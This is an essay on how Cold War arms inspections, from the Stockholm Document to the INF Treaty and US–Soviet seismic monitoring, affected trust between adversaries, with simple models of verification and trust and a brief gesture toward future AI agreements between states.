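# Trust but verify: what Cold War arms inspections did to trust between adversaries, and what they suggest for AI

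## Verification, trust and four claims about how they relate

On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan, the US president, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the White House. Both countries agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors onto their territory to check. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, said the two sides had listened to an old Russian maxim, *doveryai, no proveryai* (trust, but verify). "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev interrupted, with a smile according to the Los Angeles Times' *Historic Missile Treaty Signed*. "I like it," said Reagan, and claimed that no agreement in history had stricter verification rules. More than thirty years later George Shultz, Reagan's secretary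 of state, said of the inspections, "People said we could never get that but we did," in The World's *As landmark nuclear treaty fades, its Cold War authors ask ‘What next?’*.

Reagan learned the saying "trust but verify" from Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who met him many times between 1984 and 1987. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and advised him to learn some. This one is probably younger than he supposed. English-language publications often credit Lenin, who urged his followers to put no faith in words and to check what people had done, but the sentence does not appear in his works. Vladimir Dal's vast collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it either. Konstantin Dushenko, a scholar of proverbs, traces the set phrase to 1938, late in Stalin's Great Purge. In January of that year the Central Committee condemned local party organisations for persecuting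 members indiscriminately, and on 7 February *Pravda*, the party newspaper, ran a leading article entitled "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify". The article told officials that only an enemy gained from spreading blind distrust, and that they should both trust people and supervise them. The maxim therefore began as advice to superiors about subordinates, but Reagan applied it between equals, who could not dismiss or arrest each other.

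The saying "trust but verify" also seems contradictory, since someone who trusts another party has no obvious reason to check on it. Later US secretaries of state noticed this and changed the wording. John Kerry, announcing a plan in 2013 to remove Syria's chemical weapons, preferred "verify and verify", and Mike Pompeo in 2020 recommended "distrust and verify" for dealings with China. People who now propose agreements on artificial intelligence between rival states look back to the same Cold War precedent, so it is worth knowing how the inspections affected trust.

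### Verification, trust and reliance

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. The judgment is partly political. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) point out in *Trust or verification?* that a government has to decide whether what it has seen amounts to cheating, whether the cheating matters militarily, and whether it has found out early enough to respond. Two governments can therefore reach different conclusions from the same photographs.

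Cold War governments monitored each other in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help. On-site inspection is a visit by inspectors from the other side or an international body to a place where they can check compliance. The distinction matters for trust because a state must agree to admit inspectors, and in doing so accepts that they may see more than the missiles they came to check.

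Trust is harder to define. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, called it "acceptance of vulnerability to harm that others could inflict" but which we judge they will not inflict. This definition requires both exposure to harm and a favourable expectation. A hostage is exposed to his captor without trusting him. The definition most widely used across disciplines, by Denise Rousseau and her co-researchers, treats trust as a state of mind, an intention to accept vulnerability. Aaron Hoffman, who studies international conflict, calls the intention trust only once it is turned into action. Hoffman's definition is more convenient for studying treaties, since archives record what governments did more reliably than what their leaders felt.

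Reliance is broader than trust. It means counting on another party's behaviour for any reason, including that someone watches or would punish that behaviour. A shopkeeper may rely on customers to pay because there is a camera over the till, but he trusts them only to the extent that he would expect them to pay without it. Similarly, a government may rely on its rival to comply because inspectors would catch a breach. Whether it also trusts the rival depends on what it expects would happen if the inspectors left.

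### Can one check on someone one trusts?

In *Trusting relationships in international politics* (2014), the international relations scholars Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka argue that states that trust each other drop their hedges or never adopt them. Hedges are the precautions a state takes in case the other side lets it down. Keating and Ruzicka cite the alliance between the United States and Japan as an example of such trust. Researchers usually look for trust in cooperation, in leaders' talk about trust, or in a deliberate acceptance of vulnerability. Keating and Ruzicka argue that all three signs mislead, and would make the US–Soviet relationship count as trusting when it was not. On their account, trust removes the sense of risk, so a government that feels exposed and takes precautions does not trust. An inspection regime looks like a hedge, so a treaty full of inspections would be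 evidence that trust was missing.

Wheeler and colleagues concede that in a settled friendship, such as that between Britain and the United States, officials may not consciously notice their exposure. But they think Keating and Ruzicka cannot account for the beginning of trust, when a leader knows that the other side could hurt him and goes ahead because he does not expect it to. They also distinguish doubts about the other leader's authenticity (whether he means no harm) from doubts about his capacity (whether he can deliver what he promises against opponents at home). A president can be sure of his counterpart's good intentions and still want inspectors, because he is unsure who will be in office in three years.

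The evidence on hedging poses a problem for both camps. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, followed the relations of Europe's microstates with their partners over several centuries and found that most of them hedged, through opt-out clauses, a large share in joint decisions, and agreements that expire unless renewed. Since these relationships are mostly friendly, either trust between states is very rare or some hedging is compatible with it.

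Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the inspecting state's trust from the host's. The inspecting state is guarding against being wrong about the host, while the host lets a possible enemy see its bases and factories and relies on that enemy not to use what it sees. Keating and Ruzicka's test detects the inspector's precaution, and Wheeler and colleagues' test detects the host's risk. Under a reciprocal treaty like INF, each government is both inspector and host, so the same treaty can be evidence of both distrust and trust.

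### The four claims

One long-standing view is that verification builds trust. Allan Krass of Hampshire College described this as the working assumption of American officials in "The politics of verification", a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States, he wrote, began with no confidence and expected it to grow as evidence of compliance accumulated. Soviet negotiators professed the reverse. They held that states sign treaties meaning to keep them, so confidence exists from the day of signing and only evidence of cheating can reduce it. At the signing of the INF Treaty in 1987, Reagan said he hoped the treaty would be the beginning of a working relationship. Krass also cites some experimental support for the idea that verification builds trust, from studies in which people who had first cooperated trusted each other more in a later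 competitive situation than people who had not. Those studies tested cooperation, however, and inspections also involve surveillance.

Others have argued that verification displaces trust. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet negotiator, told the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in 1981 that verification should not rest on a principle of total distrust. In 1984 a writer in the Soviet military press dismissed NATO's proposals for greater openness as legalised espionage that would only bring suspicion into relations between states. Soviet officials had much to gain from saying this, and Krass does not take them at face value, but he found better reasons for the worry. In one experiment, student supervisors each oversaw two workers, one they could watch closely and one they could hardly watch at all. The two produced the same amount, and the supervisors knew it. When asked which worker needed closer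 watching, almost all the supervisors chose the one they had already been watching, because he might have worked only when observed, while the other had shown that he worked unobserved.

Krass also argues that travellers put up with airport searches, and taxpayers with audits, because they accept the authority behind them or have no alternative. No one has such authority over two superpowers. He thought that tactless inspections between equals could increase hostility.

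The most common American position was that verification substitutes for trust. In *The Faces of Verification*, written for the RAND Corporation, Perry (1977) observed that governments sign treaties without verification when they trust one another enough, or when violations would be obvious or would not matter. He thought that neither condition held for the US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972, and so they needed verification. In Washington it became almost compulsory to disclaim trust before recommending a treaty. William Colby, a former head of the CIA who campaigned for arms control, did so, as did Walter Mondale in his 1984 television debate with Reagan. Krass called this a credibility ritual, by which speakers showed that they were not naive. John Kerry did the same in 2015 when he denied that the Iran nuclear deal depended on trust at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the claim more rigorously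 in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that with enough monitoring each side would detect cheating at once and respond, which leaves "no need for trust" and makes it irrelevant whether either side has aggressive aims.

The opposing claim is that verification presupposes trust. Roland Timerbaev, a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, wrote in 1983 that arms agreements had to start from some mutual trust. Krass reached a similar view from the American side. Wheeler and colleagues make the same argument about the INF Treaty, which they think Gorbachev could accept only after he changed his mind about Reagan.

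The dispute between the last two claims goes back to the first weeks of nuclear diplomacy. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which required a working system of international control before the United States gave anything up. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should ban the weapons first and then work out how to enforce the ban. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, later compared the Americans to hunters arguing over which mothballs will best preserve a bearskin while the bear is still in the woods. The Soviet side regarded inspection without disarmament as spying, while the American side saw no value in promises that could not be checked.

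The four claims can overlap. Two governments may need some trust to start inspections and then gain more trust from them, which is roughly Krass's conclusion. But each claim implies a different history. If verification builds trust, a state's demands for access should ease as inspections keep finding no violations. If it substitutes for trust, a treaty should work while hostility stays the same, and confidence should disappear when the inspectors leave. If it displaces trust, hostility should rise as access increases. If it requires existing trust, political relations should improve before inspections begin.

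### When one side presumes that the other cheats

Krass (1985), in *Verification and Trust in Arms Control*, argued that inspections that find no violations do not necessarily build trust. He had in mind the view, influential in Reagan's first term, that a Marxist-Leninist state cheats by its nature and that any apparent compliance hides the real cheating. Under such assumptions, he wrote in a passage that Wheeler and colleagues quote, it is "impossible to imagine verification leading to a growth of trust". He expected verification to lead instead to demands for more verification and to greater distrust.

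In the SIPRI chapter, Krass argues that one illegal missile proves a breach, but no number of empty sheds proves compliance, since something may be hidden where nobody looked. A government already convinced that the other side cheats will then assume that a clean result was staged. Krass's example is the American analyst Amrom Katz, who attributed the success of US intelligence in tracking Soviet missiles to Soviet cooperation. Katz said the Soviets had made the job difficult but not impossible, so nobody could tell how well the same methods would work if they really hid something. Krass also cites the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s. Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy had no evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles in large numbers, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was about to.

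Even a count of weapons can fit both honesty and cheating. Krass describes a scheme in which a state moves an agreed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters, and opens some shelters at random so that the other side's satellites can look inside. In an invented example, the treaty allows 100 launchers among 1,000 shelters, and the host opens 50 shelters. An honest host should reveal about five launchers, and a host with 50 launchers too many should reveal seven or eight. If the satellites see six, that is well within the normal scatter for either host, so an analyst who expected honesty and one who expected cheating can both report that the data fit their expectations.

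Such prejudice can lead people to distrust an adversary or to trust one, even when they don't lack information. Krass mentions a study of John Foster Dulles, secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, which found no correlation between what the Soviet Union did and what Dulles said about it. He also mentions Stalin, who was so sure that Hitler would keep their pact that he ignored plain signs of the invasion in 1941.

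Krass thought that evidence of compliance produces confidence only where there is a willingness to be convinced. He compared the evidence to water vapour, which can fill a cloud at the right temperature and density without producing rain, because raindrops need specks of dust or ice to condense around. The willingness to be convinced corresponds to the speck, and he traced it to a shared sense of danger and a shared interest in reducing it.

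Krass's analogy proves less than he suggests. His argument holds completely only for an observer who allows no chance that the other side is honest. Few governments consist entirely of such observers. A cabinet contains some members who can learn and some who cannot, and the outcome depends on which of them prevail. Krass also wrote before Gorbachev had accepted any on-site inspections, so he could not test his argument against a record of intrusive visits between the superpowers.

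### What an inspector sees besides the weapons

Krass treats distrust as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman think this misses why most arms agreements fail. Arming costs both sides money and often leaves them no safer relative to each other, so a deal to stop should leave both better off. If the only problem were that each side might cheat in secret, they could solve it by letting each other inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom do this because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance also reveals secrets a rival could exploit.

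In their model one state (B) may arm in secret and the other (A) may respond with war or with arms of its own, both of which are costly. In each period A offers a settlement of whatever they dispute, and B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. Suppose that B stays closed, so that A has only its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal can then hold only if

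δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to invest in new weapons. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had them, V is what it would get if the deal broke down, λ is the chance that one period's investment succeeds, k is the cost of investing, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value that the deal saves by avoiding arms and war, which is the most that A can offer B for complying. The bracket in front of S is the chance that B forfeits this reward, either because the investment succeeds and everyone can see the result, or because it fails but A's surveillance detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ.

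A higher τ makes more deals possible, and sending inspectors is the obvious way to raise it. But inspectors also change what each side could expect from a war, because they may recruit informers, learn where a base is weak, or supply coordinates for an air strike. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough that neither side gains by cheating, and secure enough that inspections do not give the visitor a dangerous advantage over the host. If the access needed to deter cheating would also give the visitor such an advantage, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save.

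Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained inferior. The most successful limits of the period covered only the building of large warships, which navies could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

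Krass's account of the "Open Skies" proposal fits the theory well. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other's reconnaissance flights and exchange military blueprints. Documents show that his government sincerely feared a surprise attack and hoped to lessen that fear. They also show that the US Strategic Air Command had enough weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The flights that would have reassured Washington would also have provided that information, so the Soviet Union could have had reason to refuse, as it did, even if it was not hiding a violation. Americans were also uneasy at the thought of being inspected. Colby doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

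The trade-off is an objection to the simple version of Coe and Vaynman's own remark about trust. Monitoring may free the visitor from any need to trust the host, but it leaves the host somewhat at the visitor's mercy. A host that agrees because the secrets on view are too minor to matter has made a calculation that involves no trust. A host that agrees to reveal important secrets because it expects the visitor not to use them is trusting in exactly the sense Baier describes. The two look alike from outside, and much of the argument over particular treaties is about which one happened. In a later book, Vaynman suggests a mixture of the two. Uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

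### How much trust a treaty needs

A model with invented numbers illustrates how verification can replace some trust while still requiring some. The general idea comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust as how likely one side thinks it is that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd has also worked out when rivals can reassure each other.

Suppose a government gains 3 if it signs a treaty and both sides comply, loses 6 if the other side cheats unnoticed, and gets 0 without a treaty. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other side acting in good faith. Without inspections, the treaty's expected value is 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3.

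If inspections catch 90% of cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 1, the average loss from dealing with a cheat falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The government will then sign if 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) is positive, which means *p* must be above 1/3, half the level of trust the treaty needed without inspections.

But suppose inspections are mutual, and being inspected exposes secrets worth 0.5 to the government, whether or not the other side cheats. The threshold then rises from 0.33 to 0.44. In general it equals (*L* + *c*)/(3 + *L*), where *L* is the average loss from cheating and *c* is the value of the exposed secrets.

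| Terms of the treaty | Average loss from a cheat | Good faith needed to sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No inspections | 6 | 0.67 |
| Inspections catch half of all cheating | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Inspections catch 90% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Inspections catch 90%, exposed secrets cost 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Inspections catch 90%, exposed secrets cost 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

In the last row, *c* cancels the benefit of the inspections, so the government needs as much trust as it did without them. If *c* were 3, it would refuse even a partner it knew to be honest. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Their remark that trust becomes unnecessary is correct at the other extreme, where inspectors catch every breach in time to prevent any loss and learn nothing else, because *L* and *c* are then both zero and any *p* will do. With an exposure of 0.5, there is again a threshold, at about 0.17.

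The model simplifies by giving the government only one decision and by treating the loss of secrets as equally harmful whether the other side is hostile or friendly. A hostile visitor would presumably make more use of the secrets, so the host's risk would depend on trust even more than the table shows.

### What clean inspections can teach

The thresholds are the levels of trust a government needs at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows whether inspections then add to that trust. Suppose an honest state always passes an inspection and a cheat passes with probability *q*. After one clean inspection, the probability the government assigns to the other side being honest goes from *p* to *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

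If a state starts with a belief of 0.3 that its adversary is honest, and cheats pass half of all inspections, one clean visit raises that belief to 0.46, a second to 0.63 and a third to 0.77. Better inspections raise it faster, so if only one cheat in ten could pass, a single clean visit would take it from 0.3 to 0.81. This is the most favourable setting for the claim that verification builds trust.

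The result depends on *q*. If a cheat would always pass, because it keeps its illegal missiles at a site nobody visits, then *q* is 1 and the belief stays at 0.3 after any number of clean visits. Krass's suspicious official thinks honest states sometimes make paperwork mistakes, while a cheat stages everything perfectly. If honest states pass nine times in ten and cheats always pass, a clean visit lowers the belief from 0.3 to 0.28. If an official's belief starts at zero, it stays there whatever he sees, a case Krass called hopeless.

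An opportunist is a state that would cheat if it could get away with it but complies because inspectors would catch it. It passes every inspection honestly because there are no violations to find. The government learns that the treaty is working and that it can rely on the other side while the inspections last. It learns nothing about what the other side would do without them, so its trust stays at 0.3. Krass's student supervisors reasoned this way about the worker they had watched.

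In the model in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, the same difficulty arises for rewards and punishments in general. If a state promptly returns good for good and bad for bad, hostile rivals have a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of their intentions. A laxer response makes good behaviour more informative but secures less cooperation from hostile rivals. In arms control, the regime that best secures compliance may therefore be the one that reveals least about motives. A long run of clean inspections is thus weak evidence of trust, though it may be excellent evidence that a treaty is working.

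A government may also never get the inspections that would persuade it to sign. If its belief starts at 0.3 and cheats pass inspections half the time, it needs a belief of 0.54 before it will sign. Two clean inspections would raise its belief to 0.63, but they can't take place until it signs. A patient government might accept the expected loss of the first round for the sake of what it would learn, but a nervous one, or one with a hostile legislature, will not.

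Kydd's work on reassurance suggests that a state can build trust through gestures that a trustworthy state is readier to risk than an untrustworthy one. Consent to inspection may be such a gesture. If every honest state would admit inspectors and only half of the dishonest ones would, the invitation alone raises the other government's belief that the state is honest from 0.3 to 0.46. The invitation is evidence of honesty because it is dangerous for a state that is hiding illegal missiles. But an opportunist that means to comply while the inspectors are present risks only its secrets, as an honest state does, so the invitation doesn't distinguish between those two.

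## The first inspections on Soviet soil, 1986 to 1989

The Soviet Union did not invite inspectors for four decades after the Second World War, although it had earlier proposed international inspection. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history of Soviet policy by two Foreign Ministry officials, begins with the 1920s. A Soviet draft treaty of March 1928 would have sent international inspectors to any state under well-founded suspicion and established permanent workers' control in arms factories. A draft from the previous month barred retired officers and large shareholders in the arms industry from the inspecting bodies. The Western majority rejected the treaty in 1929, and the US government had already told its delegates that it would not tolerate inspection by foreigners.

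### Why Moscow refused

The positions reversed once the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, Moscow was the weaker side and did not want inspectors gathering intelligence on its forces while nobody was disarming. It refused Eisenhower's Open Skies flights for the same reason. They add that Western governments' insistence on on-site inspection was at times "nothing short of obsession", and that this created a distrust of inspection that became a fixed bias. If they are right, the demand for inspection displaced trust even though no inspections took place. Kokeyev and Androsov worked for the ministry that had refused inspection, and their explanation conveniently shares the blame with the West. But by 1990 the ministry had given up its old position and had less reason to defend it.

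The two sides came closest to agreement in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In 1960 it asked for twenty visits a year. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three. The United States lowered its request to seven early in 1963, and the bargaining stalled. Khrushchev felt cheated because he believed American officials had hinted that three would be enough.

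Suppose, for illustration, that instruments abroad recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would have a 6% chance of reaching the site of a single illegal test, and seven visits a 14% chance. If there were five illegal tests, the chances of reaching at least one of the sites would be 28% and 55%. Seven visits would therefore have been much more useful than three against a persistent cheat, though neither number would have done much against a single test.

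Khrushchev's own explanation, in his memoirs, was that inspectors travelling around the country would have discovered how weak it was, which might have encouraged an attack. Britain had the same fear between the wars, according to Coe and Vaynman. In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor with its own instruments. The Soviet Union and the United States went on testing underground.

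### The Stockholm Document

Moscow first gave way on inspections in a negotiation about military exercises. In January 1984, soon after Soviet delegates had walked out of the nuclear talks, 35 states (the United States, Canada and all of Europe except Albania) met in Stockholm to look for ways to prevent anyone from mistaking an exercise for the start of an attack. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* reconstructs the talks from British, French and American archives. NATO proposed practical measures, including inspections and advance notice of exercises. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The two sides eventually agreed to discuss a pledge against the use of force alongside the practical measures.

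Inspection remained the hardest point. By the spring of 1986 the British ambassador to the talks was reporting that most diplomats thought the chance of success was no better than even. Britain and West Germany were therefore ready to settle for less than they had asked for, and drafted a compromise. The German version would have strengthened the rules for invited observers instead of requiring on-site inspection.

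On 26 June 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev took the unusual step of inviting Oleg Grinevsky, his ambassador in Stockholm, to a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Grinevsky favoured accepting inspection. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, opposed it, and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, adds that the KGB also resisted, and credits the decision to Gorbachev, Grinevsky and Eduard Shevardnadze, a foreign minister new to diplomacy who gave his negotiators more say. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not the deciding factor, though others have supposed that the shock made the leadership more open.

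Gorbachev had been working to bring the officers under his control since he took office. An American intelligence assessment, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), describes how he kept senior officers away from his predecessor's funeral and made the defence minister only a candidate member of the Politburo, though the previous two ministers had been full members. A weaker general secretary with the same view of inspection might have lost the argument with the officers.

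Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm in late August to announce the change. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer West Limited Flyovers of Maneuvers*, he offered to let foreign observers watch exercises from the air, but only in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews. He said a foreign plane could be full of equipment for spying on installations unrelated to the exercise, and added, "It is not the pilots who inspect, but the inspectors." NATO had wanted to use its own aircraft and now proposed planes from a neutral country such as Switzerland. Michael Freney, a Washington specialist on the two alliances, compared the Soviet offer to playing cards with somebody else's deck, because the host could cut off the inspectors' communications just as they saw an attack coming.

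Both objections were reasonable, since visitors may use a plane they control to collect secrets and hosts may use one they control to hide violations. This is why the trade-off between transparency and security is hard to negotiate away. Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow called Grinevsky and his military adviser home for consultations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks* reported, and Warsaw Pact delegates said the alliance had gone as far as it could. The conference stopped its clock on 19 September to stay formally within the deadline and adopted its document on the 22nd. The two sides would choose the aircraft by mutual agreement.

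The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 kilometres deep, and had asked for 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. Under the Stockholm agreement, states' duties grew with the size of the exercise.

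| Size of the exercise | What the state had to do |
| --- | --- |
| 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify all the other states 42 days ahead |
| 17,000 troops | Invite up to two observers from each of them |
| More than 40,000 troops | Announce it by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Announce it by 15 November two years before |

Lower thresholds applied to amphibious landings and parachute drops. A state could also hold an exercise without notifying anyone beforehand if its own troops had no warning of it. It had to admit observers to such an exercise only if it lasted more than 72 hours.

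Unlike observers, who were guests at announced exercises, inspectors came because another state suspected an unannounced one. This was a form of challenge inspection, a visit demanded because of a particular suspicion. The requesting state had to give its reasons, and the host could dispute them but could not use its objections to refuse or delay the visit. The host had 24 hours to reply and had to let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. A team had at most four inspectors, who could split into two groups and had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They brought their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and officers of the host state accompanied them. The inspectors sent a report to all the participating states.

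Inspectors could not enter military installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft or other places normally closed to visitors, though the host had to keep such areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state. The sixteen members of NATO could therefore demand only three inspections of Soviet territory a year between them.

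According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, states carried out five inspections under the agreement in 1987, its first year. One was an American inspection of a Soviet exercise near Minsk at the end of August. More followed in 1988, including one in August in which four West German officers spent three days checking Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

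There were too few visits to teach either side much about the other's intentions, and their scope was narrow. Satellites could usually show that a division had left its barracks, and inspectors could better estimate its size and purpose, but an army that meant to deceive had little reason to do so in the one place inspectors might visit. A run of clean reports was therefore good evidence only that states were announcing their exercises.

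American officials were also cautious, and relied on inspection rather than trust. In the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the record of a congressional commission hearing held nine days after the agreement, the chief US negotiator, Robert Barry, said that the agreement would bring greater openness if states implemented it, but "that if is a big if". He called mandatory inspection perhaps the most significant advance and said that the new provisions would make it easier to verify compliance. He added that the first challenge inspections would also help in designing checks for arms treaties, which would be harder to monitor.

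It is less clear whether Gorbachev needed to trust the Americans before he could agree. His view of Reagan had begun to change after their first meeting in November 1985, but relations with Washington got worse in the spring of 1986. The United States bombed Libya in April, and Moscow cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers in response. Gorbachev's decision in June also risked little, since the inspectors would see fields full of soldiers and not the inside of a missile base. The strongest sign that he acted on more than calculation is that he conceded more than the Anglo-German compromise asked for. An official in Washington, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, gave a more ordinary explanation, that Gorbachev wanted to avoid looking inflexible and could not get broader disarmament talks without first settling the smaller issues in Stockholm.

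### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the diplomats argued about aircraft, American scientists were already working near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations in eastern Kazakhstan. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reports that a team from three American universities established the first of three stations near the site on 9 July 1986. The NRDC's Thomas Cochran told reporters he hoped to show that such stations could monitor a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

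The scientists were also entering a dispute about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, though both said they were observing the limit. The Reagan administration said Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists outside the government thought the tests only appeared to exceed it because American analysts were estimating their size with a formula better suited to Nevada.

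Analysts estimated the yield of an explosion from its seismic magnitude with a formula of the form

m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and b is about 0.75 for large explosions. The value of a depends on the rock that the waves cross. Under Nevada, where the United States tested its weapons and knew their yields, the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the signal. Under eastern Kazakhstan it is older and colder and lets the waves through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there.

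Suppose that a, the constant in the formula relating an explosion's seismic magnitude to its yield, is 0.35 higher for Kazakhstan than for Nevada, which is near the middle of the range seismologists discussed. An analyst who ignores the difference will overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.35/0.75, or nearly three, so a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 440. The US government did correct for the difference, but its critics thought the correction was too small. An analyst who corrects by only 0.2 will still estimate the 150-kiloton test at about 240 kilotons and report a violation. The charge of cheating therefore depended on the value of a for Kazakhstan, which nobody could determine from outside the Soviet Union.

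The new stations provided evidence about that number. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, earlier recordings from the region around the test site had come only from Iran, Afghanistan and India, along paths that crossed tectonically active ground. The Kazakh stations recorded earthquakes, background noise and, in September 1987, chemical explosions of ten and twenty tons that the partners set off for them to record. The recordings showed that the site was quiet and that high-frequency waves travelled well there, as the critics had expected. But the stations did not measure the yield of any Soviet bomb. Moscow had suspended its tests before the Americans arrived, and when it resumed them in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion.

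To settle the value of a, each side needed to independently measure the yield of at least one explosion at the other's site. The two governments arranged this in the Joint Verification Experiment, which they agreed at the Moscow summit in May 1988. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The two sides had agreed that both explosions would be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

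The American team used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole drilled close to the one that held the bomb. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface timed how fast it shortened. The scientists could calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the known properties of the rock, without assumptions about the mantle. Seismographs recorded the same explosion, so the scientists could put the magnitude m and the yield Y into the formula and solve for a.

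CORRTEX required the visitors to work for weeks within metres of a live nuclear weapon, and a cable that close could in principle pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design. The rules signed in 1990 therefore let the host fit a device that blocked signals not needed to measure the yield. Critics in the United States argued that CORRTEX was unnecessary, since a few calibrated explosions would make seismographs accurate enough. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that the record of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after its signature.

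Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), give the private scientists a large share of the credit. They argue that the project showed military and political leaders that mutual monitoring worked, exposed the charges about yields as mistaken, and got the stalled talks moving, which politicians had failed to do. The timing fits this account, since official talks on testing opened in November 1987, after more than a year of work in Kazakhstan. But by then Gorbachev had accepted inspection in Stockholm and the superpowers were about to sign the INF Treaty, so the talks might well have opened without the seismologists. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the scientists publicly showed that Soviet authorities would let Americans run instruments near a test site.

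Of the three openings, this one best supports the claim that verification builds trust. Evidence from the other side's territory corrected a suspicion that had been at least partly a measurement error. Krass's convinced sceptic, who takes every clean result as staged, had less room to object here, because a calibration constant does not depend on anyone's politics. The constant increased confidence only that the Soviet Union had kept to one limit, and could not show whether it would have done so without seismic monitoring. The Academy and the NRDC also needed some trust to begin with, because each admitted the other side's scientists, or worked under its rules, before any official agreement protected them.

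### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The yield dispute ended largely in Moscow's favour, but another accusation from the same years turned out to be true. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could also help direct interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region of central Siberia. It was far from any coast and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

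The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later it dropped the "almost certainly". Moscow replied that the station would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its new radars in Greenland and Britain. As Wheeler and colleagues point out, Soviet cheating had by then become a highly politicised issue in Washington, and people who distrusted the administration's other charges had some reason to distrust this one.

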